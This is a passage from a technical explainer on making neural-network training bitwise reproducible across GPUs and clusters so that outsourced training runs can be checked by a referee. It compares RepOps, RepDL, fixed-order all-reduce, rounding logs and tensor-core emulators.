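Fixing the order of every floating-point sum rules out some of the fastest hardware. Modern GPUs have matrix units, which Nvidia calls *tensor cores*, that multiply and add blocks of numbers in one instruction. Kernel code can control the order of these instructions but not the arithmetic inside them. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, report that this arithmetic does not follow IEEE 754 and varies between vendors. According to *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026), software cannot make the results of matrix units reproducible across devices. Yang and colleagues found that two kinds of matrix instruction on the same chip, the GB300, give matching results for 16-bit inputs but not for 8-bit floating-point inputs. These limits help explain why RepDL and the first version of RepOps supported only FP32, the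 format for which Arun and colleagues found the widest compliance with IEEE 754.

Integers avoid the problem because adding them involves no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't change the result as long as the total fits in the available bits. Open-1B therefore converts the inputs of most of its large matrix multiplications to int8, the 8-bit whole numbers from −128 to 127. The tensor cores multiply these numbers and add the products in int32, which can hold totals up to 2³¹ − 1.

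The largest possible product is (−128) × (−128) = 16,384, or 2¹⁴. Dividing 2³¹ − 1 by 2¹⁴ gives just under 131,072, so a sum of up to 131,071 products always fits. A sum of 131,072 products could reach 2³¹, which exceeds the limit by 1.

Open-1B stays well below this limit. Its forward pass uses sums of 2,048 or 5,632 products. The longest sums are in the weight gradients, which add contributions from all 16,384 tokens of a micro-batch. These sums cannot exceed 2²⁸, an eighth of the limit. A client who wanted micro-batches of 150,000 tokens would have to split them or show that the largest values can't occur together. If the hardware wraps a total that exceeds the limit around to negative numbers, the result is wrong but still the same in any order of addition. If the hardware holds the total at the maximum, the result again depends on the order.

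The steps before and after the integer multiplication still need the floating-point rules. Before the multiplication, the kernel divides each input by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Afterward, it converts the int32 total to floating point and rescales it. A total near 2²⁸ has more binary digits than the 24 that FP32 can hold, so this conversion can round as well. Before converting gradients to int8, Open-1B also applies a Walsh–Hadamard rotation, a fixed pattern of additions and subtractions that spreads unusually large values over many entries. Donaghy and colleagues report that the rotation cuts the relative error of the weight gradients from about 5 percent to about 1 percent.

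### Adding contributions as they arrive

Open-1B does not use int8 in the backward pass of attention, where the order of addition can also change the result. The gradient for each query is a sum of contributions from many keys. A GPU computes these in blocks, which may finish in a different order each time. If a kernel adds each block to the total as soon as it is ready, two runs on the same chip can give different results.

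Open-1B avoids this by accumulating the query gradients in 64-bit fixed point. Suppose the unit is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹². The kernel rounds each contribution to a whole number of units and then adds the whole numbers. The rounding depends only on the contribution itself, so the blocks can arrive in any order without changing the sum.

With a unit of 2⁻⁴⁰, a signed 64-bit total can reach about 8.4 million. A smaller unit lowers that limit, while a larger one turns more small contributions into zero. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the zero query gradients in their early 8-bit attention code by adding a scale factor, a common way to keep small values from becoming zero. All trainers must use the same unit and the same scale factor, if there is one, because both affect the result.

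Another solution is to store the contributions separately and add them later. Yang and colleagues describe how DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese large language model, does this in its backward pass. Each processing unit of the GPU writes to its own buffer, and the kernel then adds the buffers in a fixed order. This keeps the sums in floating point but needs memory for the extra buffers.

Floating-point sums can also be exact if the running total has enough digits. *CertiSum* (2026) uses this method to train with 4-bit floating-point numbers and get identical bits on different platforms. With exact sums, two teams don't need to agree on a fixed order of addition, because there is only one correctly rounded result. However, the method can take a lot of computation. For 64-bit floating-point numbers, Yang and colleagues give the width of the total as 2,098 bits. Xie and colleagues rejected summation methods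 that don't depend on order as too inefficient for deep learning. For int8 inputs, a 32-bit total is enough, and tensor cores already provide one.

### Random rounding with repeatable draws

Low-precision training often uses stochastic rounding, which would round 2.3 to 2 with 70 percent probability and to 3 with 30 percent probability. Over many roundings the results average about 2.3, whereas ordinary rounding would give 2 every time. But unless the random numbers come from a counter-based generator, one trainer's chip might round 2.3 up while another's rounds it down.

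The numbered position that determines each draw has to depend on both the training step and the weight's place in the model. Otherwise each weight would get the same draw at every step, and some weights might always round down. Recent versions of Gensyn's REE include reproducible stochastic-rounding kernels.

### How RepOps and RepDL compare

| Choice | RepOps | RepDL |
|---|---|---|
| Order of sums | One fixed order per kernel | In sequence, or pairwise under another name |
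| Fused multiply-add | Off in Open-1B, on in REE 0.8.0 | Allowed |
| Subnormal numbers | Zero everywhere | Kept, in line with IEEE 754 |
| Exponential, sine and similar functions | Correctly rounded | Correctly rounded |
| Division by a constant | Multiplication by a reciprocal in Open-1B's averages | Correctly rounded division |
| Number formats | FP32 at first; also BF16 and int8 in Open-1B | FP32 |
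| License | Proprietary | Open source |

RepOps and RepDL can each be reproducible on their own, but their results generally won't match each other, so a client who specifies RepOps can't accept a RepDL run, even from a careful trainer.

RepDL has the advantage that anyone can read its kernels to see the rules they follow, but it covers much less than RepOps. Microsoft describes it as an academic project that is not for production use and supports only some of PyTorch's functions. Xie and colleagues hope to add lower-precision formats but see the nonstandard arithmetic of tensor cores as an obstacle. They give no measurements of the library's speed and say only that switching to it can reduce performance "mildly". Gensyn, by contrast, has used RepOps to train a language model on 400 billion tokens.

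### Testing a kernel

The basic test is to run a kernel on two chips with the same inputs and compare every byte of the output. A small training run can test many kernels at once. Microsoft provides a script that uses RepDL to train a network to recognize handwritten digits, then prints hashes of the initial and trained models. If the hashes differ between two devices, at least one operator is not reproducible, though the hashes don't show which one. If they match, the test has covered only the matrix sizes and values used in that run.

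A kernel that adds in the wrong order will pass a test in which every number is 1, because FP32 then gives the same total in any order, up to 2²⁴. Numbers of similar size can also hide a change in grouping, so Yang and colleagues tested their kernels with two sets of inputs, one ordinary and one with numbers of very different sizes. They also ran the test on a kernel they had deliberately broken by making it add its partial sums backward, and the test caught the error. Their working kernels matched in all 154,904 comparisons.

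Yang and colleagues use a more specific test to find the order of the additions. They set every term in a sum to zero except a large number L, its negative −L and a tiny number r. The result is r if L and −L cancel before r is added, but 0 if r is added to a total that contains L but not yet −L, because rounding removes it. For the cuBLAS sum of 576 terms, they put r at position 0 and moved the adjacent pair L, −L along the row. The result was 0 until L reached position 192, where the pair lay entirely in a later part of the sum and canceled there. It was 0 again only when L was at position 383 and −L at 384, on either side of the next cut. From these changes they found the three parts of 192 terms.

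*Hawkeye* (2026) applies similar tests to tensor cores to determine the order in which they add numbers, how they treat subnormals and at which stages they normalize intermediate results. With these findings, a CPU can reproduce tensor-core results bit for bit.

A function of one FP32 number has only about 4.3 billion possible inputs, so a developer can try them all. A matrix multiplication has far too many inputs for that, but comparing the code can help. Yang and colleagues wrote a program that reads two compiled kernels and works out which additions feed into each output. If the additions have the same structure in both kernels, the program certifies that the kernels will give the same bits for any input. They compiled 51,152 kernel configurations for the GB300, and every pair that the program certified also matched when they ran it. However, the program often separates kernels whose outputs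 match. It sorted 2,720 versions of an attention kernel into 2,655 groups, although their outputs fell into only 266. The program also reads Nvidia's intermediate code, and the company's software can still change the order of additions when it turns that code into machine instructions. Even a driver update can change the bits, so anyone who relies on a passed test should repeat it after such an update.

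Agreement between chips also doesn't prove that a kernel is correct. While studying cuBLAS, Yang and colleagues found a bug that drops the last terms of some long sums. They filled two matrices with ones, so that each output should have equaled the number of terms, 8,648. The library worked in steps of 64 terms and gave 15 steps to each of nine groups of threads, so it covered 8,640 terms and dropped the last eight. An input of all ones exposes missing terms, although it can't be used to check the order of a sum. With version 13.1 of the library, the GB200 and the GB300 both returned 8,640. Two trainers with those chips would have agreed on the wrong answer, so the referee would have had no dispute to settle.

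## Making a cluster's gradient sums replayable on one machine

Reproducible kernels give the same result for one operator on two different chips. In a cluster, results can also differ because each GPU computes only part of the gradient and the cluster must add the parts together. When Arun and colleagues published Verde in 2025, RepOps gave matching results only if each party used a single GPU. They expected the same principle, a fixed order for every sum, to work across GPUs, but left the design to future work. Donaghy and colleagues implemented this approach in 2026 for Open-1B's cluster of 48 H100s, so that a single machine can replay a training step and get the same gradient as the cluster, bit for bit.

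### How 48 GPUs share a training step

Open-1B uses *data parallelism*: every GPU runs the same model on different examples, and the cluster averages the resulting gradients. In the main part of the run, each step averages the gradients of 288 micro-batches, which takes three levels of addition:

- Each GPU processes six micro-batches, one after another, and adds up their gradients. This is *gradient accumulation*.
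- The eight GPUs in each machine, or node, combine their totals in a *reduce-scatter*, which leaves each GPU with the sum for one eighth of the weights.
- The six GPUs that hold the same eighth, one on each node, combine their sums in an *all-reduce*, which gives all of them the complete result.

The last two are *collectives*, communication operations in which many GPUs combine data. Suppose two GPUs hold the gradients (1, 2, 3, 4) and (10, 20, 30, 40). A reduce-scatter leaves the first GPU with (11, 22) and the second with (33, 44). An all-reduce leaves both with (11, 22, 33, 44).

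### Why the order depends on the cluster

Training software normally leaves collectives to NCCL, Nvidia's communication library. According to *CertiSum*, NCCL chooses its method from the size of the message, the number of GPUs and the layout of the network. *The Life of a Token* (2026) compares common versions of the all-reduce and explains that the schedule determines how much data the GPUs have to send. It also determines the order of the additions. In a ring, the GPUs cut the gradient into segments and pass each segment around, and each GPU adds its own contribution when the segment arrives. Different segments start at different GPUs. In a tree, the GPUs add their contributions in pairs. Four GPUs with contributions *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* might therefore compute any of these:

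Ring, one segment: ((a + b) + c) + d

Ring, next segment: ((b + c) + d) + a

Tree: (a + b) + (c + d)

H100s and later Nvidia chips can use NVLink SHARP to speed up these sums in hardware. *Purlin* (2026), which presents a new design for GPU collectives, reports that as far as its developers know, NVLink SHARP adds the inputs in an unspecified order.

Donaghy and colleagues compared NCCL's reduce-scatter with a sum computed on a single device and found a relative difference of about 10⁻¹¹. Neighboring FP32 numbers differ by roughly one part in ten million, so this figure must describe the whole gradient rather than any single entry. Most entries were probably identical. But one wrong bit in one entry changes the hash, and an auditor with one GPU has no network from which to work out the order in which NCCL added the gradients.

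### A fixed order at each level

Gradient accumulation is the easiest level to make replayable, because it happens on one GPU. The GPU multiplies each micro-batch's gradient by 1/6 and adds it to a running total, always in the order of the data stream.

Donaghy and colleagues replaced NCCL's reduce-scatter with their own, which separates communication from arithmetic. First, every GPU cuts its gradient into eight pieces and sends each piece to the GPU responsible for it. This step only moves data, so it can't introduce rounding errors, whatever route the pieces take. Each GPU then adds the eight versions of its piece in order, from GPU 0's to GPU 7's. A GPU sends seven eighths of its gradient, the same amount as in a ring. The main disadvantage is that the receiving GPU has to store the pieces until it can add them.

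*Purlin* also adds contributions in the order of their source, but it overlaps the additions with the communication. Each GPU thread can have several contributions in transit while it adds an earlier one, and it works on separate totals for several weights at once. As in matrix multiplication, only the additions within one sum have to run in order.

Open-1B uses *recursive doubling* to add gradients across nodes. With four nodes, node 0 first exchanges sums with node 1, and node 2 with node 3. Each node adds the sum it receives to its own. Node 0 then exchanges its new total with node 2, and node 1 with node 3. After two rounds, all four nodes have computed (n₀ + n₁) + (n₂ + n₃), where nᵢ is node i's contribution. With six nodes, the first four form one block and the last two another, and the cluster then adds the two blocks' sums.

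The averaging steps must also happen at fixed points in the computation. The cluster multiplies each micro-batch's gradient by 1/6 before adding it to the others, then multiplies the sum across a node's GPUs by 1/8 and the sum across nodes by 1/6. An auditor who added all 288 gradients and divided once at the end would usually get different bits.

### Replaying the step

An auditor with one machine takes the part of each of the 48 GPUs in turn:

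```
for each node, 0 to 5:
    for each GPU on that node, 0 to 7:
        gpu_sum = 0
        for each of its 6 micro-batches:
            gpu_sum = gpu_sum + gradient * (1/6)
        if this is GPU 0:
            node_sum = gpu_sum
        else:
            node_sum = node_sum + gpu_sum
    push node_sum * (1/8) onto the stack
gradient = (total of the stack) * (1/6)
```

On the cluster, each GPU sums only its eighth of the gradient, while the auditor's machine sums all of it. The results are still bitwise identical because each weight's gradient is summed separately.

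The stack in the last two lines belongs to an algorithm that Donaghy and colleagues call TreeFold. A simple running total over the nodes would need little memory, but it would add n₂ to n₀ + n₁, whereas the cluster adds n₂ to n₃ first. The auditor could instead store all six node sums and add them in the right pairs at the end. TreeFold gets the same result with less storage by adding two blocks as soon as it has two of the same size. For Open-1B's six nodes it works like this, with "0–3" standing for the sum over nodes 0 to 3:

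| Node sum added to the stack | Additions | Blocks on the stack afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0 with 1 | 0–1 |
| 2 | none | 0–1, 2 |
| 3 | 2 with 3, then 0–1 with 2–3 | 0–3 |
| 4 | none | 0–3, 4 |
| 5 | 4 with 5 | 0–3, 4–5 |

The blocks combine the way digits carry in binary, where two ones in the same column become a single one in the next. Six is 110 in binary, so the stack ends with a block of four and a block of two. TreeFold then adds these two blocks to get the total.

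In this example, TreeFold holds at most three partial gradients at once, including the one it has just received, instead of six. An FP32 gradient for 1.61 billion weights takes up about 6.4 gigabytes, so this reduces memory use by about 19 gigabytes. With eight nodes, the maximum is four instead of eight. Donaghy and colleagues also move blocks to disk until TreeFold needs them, so only the two it is adding have to be in memory.

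Open-1B also clips the gradient, scaling it down whenever its size exceeds 1. Calculating the size requires another sum across GPUs, because it adds the squares of all 1.61 billion entries, which the cluster spreads over eight GPUs per node. Clipping took effect on 343 steps, and on those steps a difference in the last bit of the size could change the scaling of the entire gradient. The published replay algorithm ends before this calculation, so the code has to specify how to group the squares.

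### A discrepancy that begins at seven nodes

Donaghy and colleagues describe in two different ways how TreeFold adds the blocks left on the stack at the end. Their text puts the largest block first, but their pseudocode starts with the lowest level, which under its own rules is the smallest block.

For six nodes, the order is (0–3) + (4–5) in the text and (4–5) + (0–3) in the pseudocode. The result is the same either way because floating-point addition is commutative.

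Seven nodes leave three blocks: A for nodes 0 to 3, B for nodes 4 and 5, and C for node 6. The two descriptions now group the additions differently. Suppose that for some weight A is 1, while B and C are both 2⁻²⁴:

Text: (A + B) + C = 1

Pseudocode: (C + B) + A = 1 + 2⁻²³

In the first line, rounding removes B and then C. In the second line, B and C add up to 2⁻²³, which is just large enough not to be rounded away.

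The discrepancy affects node counts with at least three ones in binary, which below 16 are 7, 11, 13, 14 and 15. Elsewhere, Donaghy and colleagues say the cluster's all-reduce splits the nodes into the largest possible power-of-two block and a remainder. If the cluster adds up the remainder before combining it with the large block, it computes A + (B + C), which matches the pseudocode. A client with seven nodes should therefore compare the cluster's output with a replay before starting a long run.

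### How long the all-reduce takes

Donaghy and colleagues timed their all-reduce against NCCL's. Each GPU contributed 804 megabytes, almost exactly an eighth of Open-1B's gradient in FP32, and eight groups of GPUs ran at once, as they do in training:

| Nodes | Fixed-order all-reduce | NCCL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 548 ms | 485 ms | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1,218 ms | 767 ms | 1.59 |
| 6 | 2,824 ms | 798 ms | 3.54 |

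NCCL's ring hardly slows down with more nodes, because each GPU sends its data in segments. With *N* nodes, each GPU sends a total of 2(*N* − 1)/*N* times its share of the gradient, which is 1 share with two nodes, 1.5 with four and 1.67 with six. NCCL's times grow at almost the same rate. Recursive doubling sends the whole share in every round, so it needs one full transfer with two nodes and two with four.

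Because six is not a power of two, a six-node cluster needs several more transfers that can't overlap. The block of four nodes first computes its sum in two rounds. The cluster then combines that sum with the one from the other two nodes and sends the result to all six. The number of nodes with the result can at most double in each round, so sending it to all six takes three rounds. That makes about six transfers in a row, compared with two on four nodes. Donaghy and colleagues attribute the jump to waiting for these transfers rather than to a loss of network bandwidth.

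By the same reasoning, eight nodes would need only three rounds. At about 600 milliseconds per round, as on four nodes, they would finish in about 1.8 seconds, sooner than six nodes. The slowdown at six nodes also results from recursive doubling, and other fixed orders could avoid it. As in the reduce-scatter, the nodes could send each segment to one node, add the contributions there in order, and share the results. Each GPU would then send as much data as in NCCL's ring.

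The effect on training is smaller than the ratio of 3.54, because the cluster combines gradients across nodes only once per step. In the full training program on six nodes, combining them took 2.6 seconds, while a typical step in the main part of Open-1B's run took 28 seconds. The network was also slow and did not use GPUDirect, which lets network cards read GPU memory directly.

### The cluster's shape still affects the result

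The replay works on one machine because it sums the gradients in the same groups as the original 48 GPUs. On four nodes, each of the 32 GPUs would normally accumulate nine micro-batches instead of six, which would change the grouping. Donaghy and colleagues describe replay as independent of the number of devices, which is true only if the new devices keep the original grouping. *CertiSum* also points out that they report no replay on a different number of devices.

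For refereed delegation, this means the client should specify a logical cluster, and trainers don't need a physical cluster of the same shape. A trainer with 24 GPUs could have each GPU do the work of two, as long as it kept the 48 sums separate and added them in the specified order. This would take more time and some extra memory, but the result would match.

A different order of addition could remove this restriction. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) introduces kernels that use the same binary tree for additions within and between GPUs. For a pairwise sum of eight parts, one GPU can compute the whole tree, or two can each compute half and then add their results, or four can each compute a quarter and combine theirs in pairs. The additions are the same in every case. The method suits GPU counts that are powers of two,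 and the kernels are for running models rather than training them.

*CertiSum* gets the same freedom in training by making the sums exact. It tested this by training Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, for 200 steps on AMD GPUs and changing the cluster every 40 steps. The run used one, four, two, four and then two GPUs, with three different ways of dividing the work. Its losses, weights and optimizer states matched those of a run on one GPU bit for bit. A version of the same program without exact sums began to differ at step 41, immediately after the first change, and its loss later differed by up to 4.2 percent on one of the two datasets.

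*CertiSum* needs more than exact addition because its 4-bit format gives each block of 32 numbers a shared scale. If each GPU formed blocks from its own part of a tensor, dividing the work differently would put some numbers into different blocks and round them differently before they were added. *CertiSum* therefore assigns numbers to blocks by their position in the whole tensor. It also keeps the partial sums from different GPUs unrounded until it has combined them. Its results on changing clusters are stronger than Open-1B's, but they come from short runs on at most four GPUs.

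### Parallelism that Open-1B does not cover

Open-1B is small enough to train with data parallelism alone. Larger models usually need to be split across GPUs, and each way of splitting them raises its own problems for reproducibility.

*Tensor parallelism* divides individual matrix multiplications. If each GPU computes different outputs, every sum stays on one GPU and its order doesn't change. But if the GPUs divide the terms of each sum, they have to combine partial results with a collective. The fixed-order methods above would work here too, but the GPUs would have to use them in every layer, so a slow collective would slow training much more than it does when used once per step. *Context parallelism*, which divides a long text among GPUs, also splits the sums inside attention. *CertiSum*'s test covers both kinds of parallelism, though only at small scale.

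Trainers with identical clusters can instead use a deterministic mode in Megatron Core, Nvidia's library for training large models. *CertiSum* lists the mode's overhead as 2 percent. The mode can repeat a run on the same cluster layout but does not provide matching results on a different layout or on another vendor's chips.

*Pipeline parallelism* puts different layers on different GPUs. This should be easier to reproduce, because the GPUs pass data from one layer to the next without splitting a sum. Gensyn supports it in REE for models of up to 72 billion parameters and states that the output stays the same when the number of GPUs changes. But REE only runs trained models. In training, several micro-batches move through the pipeline at once, so each GPU would also have to add the micro-batches' gradients in the specified order, even if it computed them in a different one.

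*Mixture-of-experts* models send each token to a few of many expert subnetworks. A router chooses the experts by comparing scores, so a difference in the last bit of a score can send a token to a different expert and greatly change its output. Some training systems also limit how many tokens an expert accepts, so a token's routing can depend on the other tokens in its group. The specification would have to fix the grouping, the rule for ties and the order in which each expert adds gradients from its tokens. Recent versions of REE include reproducible kernels for the experts' matrix multiplications, which cover the arithmetic on one GPU but not the exchange of tokens during training on a cluster.

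Asynchronous training is the hardest to fit into refereed delegation. Each GPU sends its update when it is ready, and the next GPU to start uses whatever weights are current, so the result depends on network delays and machine speeds. Even if each trainer recorded the order of arrival so that an auditor could replay it, two honest trainers would record different orders and produce different models, and the referee would have no single correct result to enforce. The client would have to set the order in advance, and fast machines would then sometimes have to wait for slow ones, which is the delay asynchronous training is meant to avoid.

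## Choosing hardware, and other ways to get exact agreement

A client that can accept more kinds of hardware can more easily find trainers who are independent of each other. But every party to a dispute, including the referee, needs a machine that can produce the agreed bits, and so far few kinds of machines can.

### Which machines run RepOps

In February 2025, Arun and colleagues benchmarked RepOps in FP32 on four Nvidia cards: a T4 with 16 gigabytes of memory, an RTX 3090 with 24, and A100s with 40 and 80. The cards come from only two generations of Nvidia chips, and the benchmarks measured speed, not whether the cards' results agreed. As evidence of agreement, Arun and colleagues pointed to a public demonstration that runs some of Meta's Llama models on a CPU and a GPU.

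FP32 also limits model size. With 8 billion parameters, the weights, gradients and Adam state take about 128 gigabytes, so even the largest card could fine-tune only a small add-on to a Llama model of that size.

By September 2026 the list of hardware was longer. The audit tool that Donaghy and colleagues released with Open-1B runs on Nvidia GPUs, including consumer cards, on x86 and ARM processors, and on Apple GPUs. But the cluster that trained the model used only H100s, so Open-1B is direct evidence that auditors can use different kinds of hardware and only indirect evidence that trainers can. Replaying a step takes the same operations as training it, so in principle the same hardware could do both, but in practice a trainer needs much more speed. Even an auditor needs a good deal of memory. Open-1B's weights and optimizer state alone take up about 16 gigabytes, so a card like the T4 could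 replay a step only if the software kept some of the data outside the card's memory.

REE, Gensyn's system for running trained models, supports a similar range of hardware. Its documentation for version 0.8.0 lists Nvidia GPUs, CPUs and Apple chips, but no AMD or Intel GPUs and no TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. AMD makes x86 CPUs as well as GPUs, so a claim that RepOps "supports AMD" may apply only to the CPUs. A client who hopes to use AMD GPUs should ask for a demonstration first.

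Support is also uneven among the chips on the list. Gensyn promises identical exponentials and sines on "every CUDA-capable GPU", which means Nvidia's. On Apple chips, according to the release notes, more operators now match CPU results byte for byte than before, but some may still not match. An experimental path for quantized models, which store their weights in fewer bits, requires an H100. Anyone checking a result from that path would presumably need an H100 too, although reproducible kernels are largely meant to let people check results on different hardware.

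Much of this list comes from the rule of matching the least capable chip. For example, RepOps treats extremely small numbers as zero on every chip because Apple's GPUs do. This rule works well for a fixed set of chips but makes it awkward to add new ones. If Gensyn added a GPU that could not follow one of the present rules, every other chip would have to change to match it, and results would change even for clients who never used the new GPU.

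The same rule favors number formats that every chip handles the same way. In 2025 that meant FP32, because fewer chips follow the standard for FP16. Int8 also qualifies, since a chip without special circuits for it is slower but gets the same answer.

### What happens inside a matrix unit

A GPU's matrix units are its fastest parts and the hardest to match. According to *Hawkeye*, Nvidia's tensor cores are at least ten times faster than the ordinary cores on the same chip for some calculations. A reproducible library that avoids them gives up most of the speed the client is paying for. Open-1B recovers some of that speed by using them for integer arithmetic. Donaghy and colleagues report that training the model with their reproducible BF16 kernels was 1.6 to 1.8 times slower than with the int8 version.

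A tensor core adds products in groups without rounding after each addition, unlike an ordinary processor. It lines up each group with its largest product, cuts off any digits outside a fixed window, and adds what remains as whole numbers. It then converts the total back to floating point, again cutting off digits instead of rounding to the nearest number. Nvidia's programming model exposes only part of this behavior, so researchers have had to work out the group size and window width by experiment.

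*Hawkeye* did this for instructions that add 16 products to a running total. To find the groups, it used large values that cancel and tiny ones that rounding can remove, much as Yang and colleagues did with cuBLAS. Repeating the test for every possible subset showed a difference between two generations of Nvidia chips:

- On Ampere, the generation of the A100, the chip adds the first eight products to the running total, then adds the other eight to the result.
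- On Hopper, the generation of the H100, it adds all 16 products and the running total at once, with a window one bit wider.

Suppose the first product is 2²⁰, the second is −2²⁰, the ninth is 2⁻¹⁰, and the rest are zero. The exact sum is 2⁻¹⁰. Ampere returns this value because the two large products cancel in the first group, before the small one is added in the second. Hopper aligns the small product with the large ones. The small product is 30 binary places below them, outside the window, so the chip drops it and returns 0.

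A programmer could imitate Ampere's groups on a Hopper chip by filling half of each instruction with zeros. This would halve the speed, and the extra bit would still change some results.

### Requiring one model of GPU

A client could avoid all of this by telling every trainer to use the same GPU and software. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested this approach for running trained models. Repeated runs gave identical bits, without any special settings, as long as the GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work among GPUs stayed the same. The exceptions were a few models with integer weights, whose kernels added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

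Cankaya also ran a language model with 7 billion parameters on seven Nvidia products and compared its internal values. Two versions of the A100 matched each other exactly, and so did two versions of the H100 and the newer H200. The A40 and the L40S matched nothing else. Cankaya attributes the mismatches to differences between chip generations, but the A40 and the A100 both belong to the Ampere generation. A client should therefore list the exact products that have passed a test, rather than only their generation.

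The software version matters as much as the chip. On the A100, upgrading Nvidia's CUDA software from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed the model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent, although upgrading from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing.

For training, a client could combine refereed delegation with Megatron Core's deterministic mode and rent one GPU of the same model to act as referee. Because the mode has low overhead, this looks like a serious alternative to RepOps, at least for a client who needs an answer soon and doesn't mind depending on Nvidia.

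The disadvantages come from the narrower choice of hardware. Trainers who all need the same expensive GPU are more likely to rent from the same few data centers. An error in Nvidia's closed libraries would affect every trainer equally. An auditor who wanted to check the run ten years later would have to find a working H100.

### Logging the close calls

In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed another solution in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. The trainer computes at higher precision than the client asked for, then rounds each layer's output to the client's format. Since two GPUs usually differ only in the last few digits, rounding removes most of the differences. But when a number falls almost halfway between two possible results, one GPU may round up and the other down. The trainer therefore logs its rounding decisions, and an auditor who repeats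 the run follows the log.

Suppose the client wants whole numbers and both parties calculate to four decimal places:

| Trainer calculates | Auditor calculates | Rounded separately | Trainer's log | Auditor uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4999 | 2.5001 | 2 and 3 | down | 2 |
| 3.0001 | 2.9999 | 3 and 3 | ignore | 3 |

The second case shows why the trainer should not log every decision. The trainer rounded 3.0001 down to 3. If it had logged "down", the auditor would have rounded 2.9999 down to 2 instead of up to 3, creating an error. The trainer therefore logs a direction only when its number is far enough from the nearest result. Srivastava and colleagues set this minimum distance separately for each kind of layer, after measuring how much its outputs differed between GPUs. A number can be at most 0.5 of the gap between neighboring results away from the nearest one. They could set the minimum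 at 0.499 of the gap for normalization, where GPUs hardly differ, but only 0.305 for convolutions, which involve long sums.

They tested the method on three Nvidia cards, an A40, a Titan Xp and an RTX 2080 Ti, calculating in 64-bit floating point (FP64) and rounding to 32-bit (FP32). They trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuned a 117-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 on Shakespeare. Every pair of cards produced identical weights, but the runs diverged when the auditor rounded without the log.

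The log is large because it has an entry for every number that a layer produces, forward and backward. Each entry has three possible values (up, down or ignore), so five entries fit into one byte, which has 256 possible values against the 3⁵ = 243 that they need. Further compression and coarser rounding helped a little:

| Log for one training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| One byte per entry | 456 MB | 92 MB |
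| Five entries per byte | 105 MB | 22 MB |
| Compressed, with coarser rounding | 91 MB | 18 MB |

Almost all of this is wasted, since the auditor needed only about 21 corrections per step on GPT-2, out of some 92 million entries. But the trainer can't tell in advance which entries will need correcting, because that depends on the auditor's GPU. With rounding five bits coarser than FP32, the auditor needed no corrections in the tests. That is encouraging, although a long run has many more chances to hit a rare case that needs one.

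Srivastava and colleagues report that their method made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. These figures probably leave out the largest slowdown, which comes from using FP64, because the baseline most likely used FP64 too. The GPT-2 baseline, without rounding or logging, took 8 seconds for a step of only 512 tokens, which is very slow for such a small model. These cards run FP64 at a thirty-second of their FP32 speed or less. Data-center GPUs such as the A100 are much faster at FP64, but Apple's GPUs don't support it.

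Arun and colleagues prefer RepOps for three reasons, which hold up to different degrees.

Their most basic objection is that nothing guarantees that differences between GPUs stay within the extra digits. This is correct. FP64 has 53 significant binary digits, so the same three numbers can give

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

and no instruction to round up or down can turn one result into the other. Ordinary training rarely produces such extreme numbers, and the experiments had no failures. But the safe distances come from measurements on typical inputs, while a referee needs a rule that protects an honest trainer on every input.

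They also object that modern training uses lower precision than FP32, but this objection is weaker. Srivastava and colleagues describe the method for any pair of formats, and tensor cores already add BF16 products with roughly the precision of FP32, so a version that rounded to BF16 might not be slow. It would have less room for error, though, because FP32 has only 16 more significant bits than BF16, while FP64 has 29 more than FP32. Close calls and outright failures would therefore both be more common. The published experiments do not cover this case.

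The log's size is a stronger objection than Arun and colleagues realized. They cite 18 megabytes per step for a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, but the figure comes from the 117-million-parameter version, with 512 tokens per step. One of Open-1B's main steps has 9,216 times as many tokens. At the same rate per token, even the smaller GPT-2 would need a log of about 166 gigabytes per step, or about 14 petabytes for 400 billion tokens.

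Refereed delegation has the same difficulty here as with asynchronous training, because two honest trainers who work independently will write different logs and end up with different models. One trainer therefore has to go first, and the other has to follow its log. This works well when a client becomes suspicious of a finished model and hires an auditor, which is the case Srivastava and colleagues had in mind, but much less well when a client wants two trainers to start at once.

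A dishonest trainer who knows the auditor's GPU could also use the log to pick the most convenient of 2ⁿ possible models, where *n* is the number of close calls the trainer finds. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this freedom is small, because switching GPUs changed the weights by less than a hundredth as much as reordering the data did. But their published correction rule allows more freedom than this argument assumes, because it doesn't check whether the auditor's own number was a close call. If the auditor calculates 2.9 and the log records "down", the rule gives 2, even though an honest trainer's GPU would not have rounded that way. The auditor can prevent this by rejecting any correction to a number that is not close to halfway.

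### Imitating the original chip

RepOps slows the trainer down so that others can check the work. With an emulator, the trainer instead uses Nvidia's fastest kernels, and the checker reproduces their results on an ordinary processor by rounding every operation exactly as the GPU did.

*Hawkeye* uses its findings about tensor cores to build such an emulator for matrix multiplication. It covers FP16 and BF16 on Ampere and Hopper, and FP8 (an 8-bit floating-point format) on Hopper. The Ada generation, which includes the L40S, follows the same pattern as Ampere. The emulator's results matched the hardware's bit for bit in 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices.

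Larger matrices need many such instructions, and the checker must know how the kernel combined them. *Hawkeye* states that the checker needs to know only which GPU did the work. That was enough for the kernels written for its tests, but with cuBLAS the checker also needs to know where the kernel split each long sum. *Hawkeye* leaves attention, convolutions and complete models to future work.

Cankaya's emulator reproduces a complete forward pass of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. This took much more than copying the tensor cores:

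- GPUs approximate exponentials, reciprocals and square roots with special circuits, whose results can be off by two units in the last place. Cankaya recorded what these circuits return for every possible input. The table for one exponential function takes up 4 gigabytes.
- The compiler had merged a multiplication and an addition inside the attention kernel, so the emulator has to round once there instead of twice.
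- cuBLAS picks a kernel according to the size of the matrices. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in its choices and had to build a catalog of them for each GPU model.

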